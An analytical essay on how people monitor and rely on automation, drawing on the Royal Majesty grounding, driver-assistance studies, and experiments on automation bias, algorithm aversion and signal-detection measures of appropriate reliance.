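On the last evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. An object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the correct one. The glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he felt no need to confirm what it was. When the master asked, he said they had passed the entrance buoy.

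The second officer took over at eight o'clock. He told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. If he had switched his radar from a 6-mile range to a 12-mile range, he would have seen Nantucket.

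His explanation for the missing buoy resembles the second layer of Nguyen's account of trust, the disposition to deflect questions. A missing buoy was a reason to doubt the GPS, and he used the GPS to dismiss it. (He had also misled the master, which is a failing of another kind.)

### Was the crew complacent?

The officers had to monitor the navigation system, and the ship ran aground because they did not notice that it had failed. They were complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense only if an optimal observer would have monitored it more. The ship had a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from stations on land and was working correctly. The chief officer and the navigator said they had occasionally compared the two receivers, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had made the deliberate comparisons the voyage required.

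Comparing the GPS position with Loran-C takes a minute or two. If each check cost $10 of an officer's time and was certain to prevent a $7 million grounding when one was coming, it would be worth making whenever the chance of a grounding was above 1 in 700,000. The GPS had worked well for about three years, or roughly 26,000 hours, which was not nearly long enough to show that the risk in any given hour was below that threshold. Near the shoals, with a buoy missing and strange lights ahead, the case for checking Loran-C was overwhelming. The officers therefore monitored less than an optimal observer would have.

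The officers' complacency only partly explains the accident. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with their overreliance on automation, but it also includes the company's failure to train them properly and deficiencies in the system's design. For example, the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read this mark. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

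Dekker and Hollnagel would have reason to object if the investigation had stopped at the officers' attitude, since new officers would then have had the same silent alarm. Bad design explains the first day well, when the crew had few signs of trouble apart from the letters on the receiver, but it explains much less about the last two hours, when lookouts were telling the second officer what they could see.

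### Supervising a partly automated car

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. But the driver may have only seconds to notice a failure, instead of a day and a half.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people drive on a test track for 30 minutes with very reliable automation. The car in front then changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. This goes further than the eye-tracking evidence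 from cockpits, because these drivers may well have noticed the danger without realising that they had to act.

Drivers can learn to stop a reminder without supervising the car much. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot who together drove about 12,000 miles with it over a month. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which stopped the warning but did not show what they were paying attention to. About half of the warnings came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the number of warnings is not a good measure of inattention.

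In August 2025 a jury in Miami had to decide how much of the blame for a lapse belonged to the driver. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her companion. McGee testified that he had thought Autopilot would help him if he made a mistake. Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

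## Automation bias: following wrong outputs and missing what the machine omits

Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did when he relied on the GPS to explain away a missing buoy. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots, described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". (A heuristic is a mental short cut.)

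A benefits officer makes a commission error if she signs a refusal because the screen displays "refuse", although the payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a missing tenancy agreement because the software, which usually warns about missing documents, gave no warning.

Neither error proves that she was biased. A forged payslip could fool both the software and an officer who read the whole file carefully. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) therefore apply the term only when the operator had access to evidence against the output. By access they mean that someone with the expertise her job requires could have recognised the conflict. Evidence that she could get only with unreasonable effort does not count. If each file took 20 minutes to read, an officer with a daily quota of 200 would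 need almost 67 hours to read them all, so she could let many errors through without being biased.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine, when an officer leaves a file closed. But the two seem to depend on workload in different ways. People in the 1993 flight simulation monitored well when monitoring was their only task. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even among people with a single task, such as reading a patient's heart trace. Competing demands on attention therefore cannot fully explain automation bias.

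Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a machine, and it can affect someone who has examined all the evidence.

### False alarms in the cockpit

In an early test in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had pilots deal with an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly told some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent of those pilots did so. Only 25 per cent of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The comparison shows that some pilots would have chosen the wrong engine anyway, but not whether the others failed to look at their instruments or looked and believed the checklist instead.

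Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials that seem to be those of the 1998 study. Pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Their preparation included a reminder that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The alerting system then falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

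A pilot might have reached the same decision by reasoning, even though it looks like unquestioning acceptance. Suppose leaving a burning engine running is 20 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one. She should then shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, and a message from a generally reliable system would easily raise it above that. This defence is weaker because she could have quickly checked the five other indicators. If they were all normal, the chance of a fire might have dropped below 5 per cent.

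Eye-tracking could show whether the pilots looked at the five indicators. A second control group could hear the same false report from a crew member, with the same indicators available. If these pilots also shut down the engine, the explanation would be how pilots respond to reports of fire, with automation playing little part.

### The same events with and without an aid

Researchers can study omission errors by comparing people who have an automated aid with people who face the same events without one. Skitka describes such an experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. It appears to be the one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

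Eighty students each kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce 6 of them and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the other instruments were always right.

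Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all 6.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
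|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on those where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a cockpit a few missed failures might easily outweigh many small improvements.

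The missed events are hard to defend as a sensible use of limited attention. The unaided students caught nearly all of them, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they kept the target centred, so the aided students seem to have gained little by watching the gauges less. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it had announced 81 per cent of events when it had announced 94 per cent. Like Nguyen's memory researcher, they had general doubts that they did not apply to particular cases.

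Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered this question after the trials, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

The commission errors are harder to interpret, because the unaided students had no wrong instructions to follow. A better control group would have received the same instructions from a person. In a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka found that participants followed an average of 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. Having a second person help watch the instruments made no significant difference.

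### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or she may have looked and given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that gave people both sources of information.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90, 80 or 50 per cent for each) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). If people discount gauges in favour of computers, the students should have sided with the computer too often. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average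 was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

Many students scored about −0.33 and many others about +0.33, a split that the average concealed. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But the preference may have been slight. The computer was more reliable in 6 of the 18 versions, the gauges were more reliable in 6, and the two were equally reliable in 6. A student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would follow the computer 12 times out of 18, for a score of +0.33.

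Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they act before checking other information, rather than because they check it and dismiss it. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because students see both readings on paper, next to their exact reliabilities, and so have already checked the other information. They also don't have to keep a target centred while they think.

Two other scenarios suggest another reason for commission errors, which is that people tend to side with whichever source calls for action. In the simulated flights, the aid usually recommended acting while the gauges indicated no need to, so Skitka's team varied which source called for action. When 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor, they tended to side with the computer if it recommended an emergency shutdown, and with the gauges if those indicated one. The pattern was similar when 69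 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating.

Skitka calls this an action bias, but it could be reasonable caution. Suppose a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time reports overheating, gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time show nothing wrong, and their errors are independent. If the chance of overheating was 50 per cent beforehand, the odds of it are now (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9), or 4 to 9. Shutting down the reactor is then the better choice if ignoring a real fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. The students did prefer a shutdown more strongly when a fault could release radioactivity. The same caution could explain some of the pilots' responses to the false fire message. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having the machine wrongly report that all is well while the instruments show a fire.

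### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues have since drawn a distinction that resembles the two explanations Skitka compared. In *weak* automation bias, a person does not try to verify the output. In *strong* automation bias, she pays attention to evidence against the output but follows the output anyway. An officer who signs a wrong refusal without opening the file shows the weak form if she could reasonably have opened it. She shows the strong form if she opens the file, sees that the payslips support the claim, and still signs because the software's output was "refuse".

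Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as close to complacency, and as negligence when much is at stake. They see strong bias as *epistemic deference*, in which a person treats another's judgement as more credible than her own only because of its source. They argue that this undermines the operator's autonomy and conflicts with her duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions. A claimant might reasonably object to the weak form because nobody considered her payslips, and to the strong form because the operator did consider them but the operator's conclusion made no difference.

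Strong bias may have contributed to two accidents during the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed errors in some displays. To judge whether this was bias, we would also need to know how long the operators had to decide and what other information they could have consulted.

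People can also follow a machine without deferring to its judgement. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives, not automation bias. In Lee and See's terms, these judges and lawyers relied on the tools without trusting them much.

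### When deference is reasonable

A sceptic may say that strong automation bias is often just good reasoning. Someone who knows that a machine is usually right and is unsure of her own judgement should sometimes follow the machine even when she disagrees with it.

Suppose the benefits officer reads a file and is 70 per cent sure that the claimant qualifies, but the software refuses the claim. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time for both kinds of claimant, and its errors are unrelated to hers, the odds that the claimant qualifies are

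(0.7/0.3) × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 1/21

She should accept the refusal. In about 1 in 22 such cases, she will replace a correct judgement with a wrong one, and a researcher who looked only at those cases would see nothing but commission errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it performs much better than people at something they cannot verify. But they deny that a user's low confidence in herself always excuses deference. They argue that trust is calibrated to the extent that it matches the system's abilities, which do not depend on the user's confidence.

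Their example is a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy but is not confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few gig workers, yet he follows it because it has usually been accurate. This is a convincing example of poor reasoning, because he relies on the system's general record despite having a specific reason to doubt it here. In the benefits office, suppose the software is right only 80 per cent of the time about self-employed claimants, and the officer is 90 per cent sure that one such claimant qualifies. The odds are then 9 × (0.2/0.8), or 2.25 to 1 in the claimant's favour, so the officer should not sign the refusal.

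The example also shows that confidence matters more than Jovchevski and colleagues allow. If the benefits officer had been only 70 per cent sure about that self-employed claimant, the odds would have favoured the refusal, even allowing for the software's weakness. Their claim that the loan officer was biased "if his decision proves to be incorrect" also seems mistaken, because his reasoning would have been just as poor if the applicant had later defaulted.

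Better evidence comes from an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when they were encouraged to cooperate by advice labelled as coming from an AI system. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

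These participants had formed their own view moments before, so they had attended to the contrary evidence. The expert condition also rules out the explanation that people will follow any advice. But participants might have changed their minds because they thought an AI system could detect patterns that an expert would miss. Researchers could test this by telling participants how accurate each adviser had been. If the AI label still had more influence when the stated accuracy was the same, a reasoned change of mind would be a poor explanation.

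### Wrong advice in medicine

In medicine, researchers often measure automation bias by counting *negative consultations*, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice from a machine. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in a 2012 systematic review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review's figures for negative consultations ranged from 6 to 11 per cent.

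A negative consultation, in which a doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a program's advice, shows that she could reach the right answer alone, but not that she changed it for a bad reason. Suppose she and the program disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them and she is right about the other 30. If she always follows the program, she will have 30 negative consultations but will also correct 70 of her own errors. Researchers therefore need to count the helpful changes too, and to know how sure she was of her first answer, since a sensible person should change her mind mostly when she is unsure.

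An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) gives clearer evidence of weak bias. They asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with having no decision support. This comparison shows that the advice caused errors. The students also looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes, which suggests how the advice misled them. It is hard to call this a careful weighing of the evidence, although someone who expects a program to be right may have a reason to look less.

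Experience does not seem to eliminate automation bias. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations about mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations. Mosier and colleagues (1998), however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Both results could be right, because expertise may help people recognize a wrong recommendation but protect them less when nothing prompts them to check.

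Reasoned judgment could partly explain the pattern among radiologists, because a beginner has more reason than an expert to think the program is more accurate than she is. A study could test this by telling each radiologist how her accuracy compares with the program's. Beginners who still followed the program on readings where they knew they were more accurate would be deferring without a good reason.

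### Anchoring in the pathology laboratory

Rosbach and colleagues showed 28 pathology experts 20 images of tissue and asked them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimates. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

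Of the 560 aided estimates, 67 moved across the threshold to agree with the AI system. In 29 cases this corrected an error, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the aided estimates, are the study's measure of automation bias.

The figure probably understates how often experts abandoned a right answer when the advice was wrong. The 560 estimates include cases where the AI system was right or the expert's first answer was wrong, and a negative consultation was impossible in those cases. If, for example, only 150 of the estimates had involved a right first answer and wrong advice, the experts would have followed the advice in a quarter of those 150.

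The AI system may not have caused all 38 changes. Without it, the experts' estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average. An expert who judged an image at 28 per cent one week could easily have said 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice. If the AI system's estimate also happened to be below 25 per cent, the change would count as automation bias. The study had no second round without advice, which would have shown how many answers cross the threshold anyway.

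Jovchevski and colleagues treat these 38 cases as examples of strong bias because the experts had already reached the right answer independently. But they had done so two weeks earlier, and Rosbach and colleagues chose that gap to limit what the experts would carry over from the first round. Any expert who had forgotten her first estimate did not know she was overriding it.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate *I* to the advice *A* that she covers in reaching her final estimate *F*:

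*w* = (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*)

An expert who begins at 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 20 per cent and settles on 30 per cent gives each estimate a weight of 0.5. In the statistical model, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final estimates, and the AI system's had a weight of 0.44. With a ten-second countdown, the AI system's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect. But an AI system's estimate is evidence about the image, and averaging it with one's own is usually sensible. When two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

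*w* = *σ*_I²/(*σ*_I² + *σ*_A²)

where *σ*_I² and *σ*_A² are the variances of the errors in the person's own estimate and in the advice. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.44 would be ideal if the variance for the AI system were about 27 per cent larger. The experts' average error did fall in the second round, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although some of this improvement could have come from seeing the images again.

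Some of the apparent anchoring might have occurred even if the experts had never seen the AI system's estimates. An expert who badly misjudged an image the first time would probably be closer to the truth on a second attempt, and therefore often closer to the AI system's estimate, which also tends to be near the truth. The missing unaided round would have measured this effect too.

Other results in the study fit both explanations. Experts who were more confident in their first estimates relied slightly less on the AI system, as people who update sensibly should. Experts still moved towards the AI system's estimates when those were worse than their own, though by less. They may have been unable to ignore a number they had seen, or they may just not have been able to tell which estimates were bad.

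A study could distinguish anchoring from treating the AI system's estimates as evidence by showing another group of experts numbers that they know a computer picked at random. These numbers give no information about the tissue, so any movement towards them would be anchoring. If experts ignored the random numbers but still moved towards the AI system's estimates, they would be treating those estimates as evidence. The remaining question would be whether they gave the estimates more weight than the system's accuracy justified.

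## Under-reliance, and how to measure whether users tell right outputs from wrong ones

People sometimes accept a machine's errors, but they also under-rely on machines, rejecting ones that would have served them better. One common form of under-reliance is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposing tendencies, and suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate.

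### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had later performed. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same eight facts about each applicant. Most participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw how accurate the model was, how accurate they were, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten cases.

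The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

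Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only 6 right. Anyone who expected 30 should have less confidence in the model after seeing that. Participants who saw only the model's errors may even have had grounds for betting on themselves, because they didn't know their own errors were worse, but those who saw both did not have that excuse. Participants also seem to have applied a double standard. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one.

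In the same airline study, however, most participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right still bet on it, whether or not they had seen its forecasts. The share was 63 per cent among those who had not seen them and 55 per cent among those who had.

Later work found limits to the effect. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappeared as the feedback showed smaller errors by the AI system or larger ones by the human forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In the 2015 studies, participants had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, so someone who thought the model was usually right but sometimes absurd could not act on that view.

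### Choosing a helper and judging its answers

An all-or-nothing choice made in advance tests what people think of a machine in general, not whether they would recognise a bad answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both in the same people, using quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents.

On one type of question, any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong answer disqualified the whole team from that question. A team could mute an AI agent beforehand to stop it from interrupting. On the other type, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, with confidence scores and explanations, and chose a final answer.

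One quiz question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent for the rest of the game. The players could still read its suggestions on the other type of question, so they had rejected only part of its help, even though muting it looks like algorithm aversion. Gor and colleagues also estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams score more points than they would have with their agents active throughout.

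The players relied on some agents for too long and gave up on others too soon. They made 73 per cent of their muting decisions later than a team with perfect foresight would have, and 18 per cent earlier, by almost ten questions on average.

The players were right 42.8 per cent of the time on their own and 81.7 per cent of the time after seeing the AI answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have yielded only 77.6 per cent. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and dropped their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7 per cent.

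These averages include many easy cases. When one AI agent agreed with the team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10 per cent. Gor and colleagues attribute the higher under-reliance to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because when two out of three sources agree, their answer is often the most likely to be right.

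With practice, the teams also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later. This is encouraging, but the players were skilled and could watch their agents succeed and fail over many rounds. A benefits officer who never hears about a decision again after signing it can't learn this way.

### Radiologists who discount the AI system

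Experts under-rely on AI systems in their own work too. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, such as a probability of pneumonia, and found that these did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which economists call *automation neglect*, and overlooked how much the predictions duplicated what they already knew.

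Discounting an AI system's evidence and forgetting that it overlaps with one's own can cause errors in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia and raises them to 4 to 1 after seeing a shadow on the X-ray. The AI system also reports odds of 4 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the AI system is responding to the same shadow, its report adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If she forgets the overlap but also discounts the AI system's evidence to 2 to 1, she will arrive at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The discounting partly corrects her other mistake, so if she stopped discounting but still forgot the overlap, she would move further from the right answer, to 16 to 1.

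*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found automation neglect in its own experiment, which used verbal recommendations instead of probabilities. As in the radiology study, participants kept giving weight to their first assessments, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the software's negative findings and 84 per cent of its positive ones. The share of positive findings they rejected fell from 30 per cent at first to 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

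The fall from 30 to 12 per cent could mean that radiologists had learned what the software could do, or that they were looking less carefully. The rates of agreement can't be used to tell which, because they don't measure who was right. Follow-up scans are of limited help. In 54 per cent of later scans of patients whom a radiologist had diagnosed with a clot against the software's advice, the radiologist and the software agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have gone.

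### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A person can also rely too much on an algorithm's advice about some people and too little on its advice about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call one version of this *selective adherence*, which means following an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. In their 2022 article on AI in public sector decisions, they tested for it with experiments in the Netherlands. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, conducted after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination against parents claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

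If users do accept wrong outputs more readily for some groups than for others, overall figures can hide it. Suppose benefits software wrongly refuses ten claimants, five from each of two groups. An officer who distrusts the first group signs off on all five refusals in that group and corrects all five in the second. She catches half the errors, as does a colleague who misses five at random, but all the people she fails belong to one group.

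### One weakness, two kinds of error

Evidence of over-reliance is compatible with evidence of under-reliance, because both can come from the same weakness. People often over-rely or under-rely on AI recommendations, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) take as a sign that people have trouble telling correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who cannot tell them apart will make both kinds of error, and how often she makes each depends on how inclined she is to accept advice.

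Suppose a machine produces 100 yes-or-no outputs, 10 of them wrong. A user who rejects an output chooses the opposite answer, which is right exactly when the output is wrong.

| What the user does | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 1 on average | 9 on average | 82 on average |
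| Rejects 50 at random | 5 on average | 45 on average | 50 on average |
| Rejects mainly wrong outputs | 6 | 3 | 93 |

The user who rejects 10 outputs at random accepts 9 of the 10 wrong ones and rejects 9 right ones. A researcher who gave her only wrong outputs would conclude that she has automation bias, while one who gave her only right outputs would find that she sometimes rejects good advice for no reason. The user who rejects 50 at random is far more suspicious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She accepts only 5 wrong outputs, but she rejects 45 right ones.

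Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone, gives separate measures of these two things. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells the signal from its absence, and *response bias* is how inclined she is to give one answer whatever she perceives. Here the signal is an error, and the user reports it by rejecting the output. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

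sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative numbers. In this model, each output looks more or less suspicious to the user, who rejects those that look suspicious enough. Sensitivity is how much more suspicious the wrong outputs look, on average, than the right ones. She leans towards accepting outputs if *c* is positive and towards rejecting them if it is negative.

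Both users who reject at random have a sensitivity of 0, since each rejects the same share of wrong outputs as of right ones. They differ only in response bias, which is 1.28 for the first and 0 for the second. The user who rejects 6 wrong outputs and 3 right ones has a sensitivity of about 2.09 and a bias of 0.79. The formulas give no result for the user who accepts everything, because her sensitivity can't be estimated without any rejections.

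"Bias" in this sense need not be a fault. If the most successful user in the table kept her sensitivity but lost her lean towards accepting, she would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 errors. She would also reject about 13 right outputs, leaving only 85 correct decisions, which is worse than accepting everything. The best response bias is

*c* = (1/*d*′) × ln[(90 × cost of rejecting a right output)/(10 × cost of accepting a wrong one)]

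When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best value for her inclination to accept is about 1.05, and she gets about 93.3 decisions right while catching only half of the errors. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as harmful, the best value is 0. A strong inclination to accept therefore suits a reliable machine whose errors do little harm, but not one whose errors could cost a family its rent. If her sensitivity is 0, she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, and changing her inclination to accept can't make up for that.

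### Measuring reliance from changes of mind

To apply these ideas to advice, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. If a doctor and an AI system both diagnose pneumonia, her final diagnosis does not show whether she relied on the system or on herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before the advice as well as after it, and count only the cases where the first answer differs from the advice. They calculate two rates:

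- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI system's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the system was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the system was wrong.

A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both. Someone who always switches would score 100 and 0, and someone who never switches would score 0 and 100.

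Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw the AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. Among the 100 people who received no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.87 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the AI reliance figure as severe under-reliance, and the self-reliance figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

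A relative self-reliance of 71.87 per cent means that people switched to wrong advice in 28.1 per cent of cases. They switched to right advice in 29.6 per cent, so they were almost as likely to change their minds when the AI system was wrong as when it was right. This corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.04. Most of them seem to have kept right answers because they tended to keep their answers whether or not the advice was right. In a second group, who also saw which words had influenced the system, people switched to wrong advice in 30.6 per cent of cases and to right advice in 38.9 per cent. Their sensitivity was about 0.23, which is better but still very low.

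It is also unclear whether people should have switched more often overall. The AI system was right on 86 per cent of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that it was right on only about half of them. Participants without explanations scored 55.5 per cent on their own and would have scored 50 per cent if they had always followed the system. Their reluctance to switch lowered their scores only when the system was right, and they could hardly tell when it was.

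*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best results achievable by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI system's recommendations. If even the best combination is hardly more accurate than the system alone, people had little to gain by telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a low score is weak evidence about their ability to do so.

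All of these methods need a first answer from the user, which limits what they can show about default trust. An officer who signs decisions unread has no first answer. If a researcher requires one, the officer has to read the file and may notice errors that she would normally have let through. The measures are better suited to people who already think about each case.

These measures also record only what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that includes both telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. An officer who spots every error but is not allowed to reverse a decision meets only the first of these conditions.

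### Distrust with and without a reason

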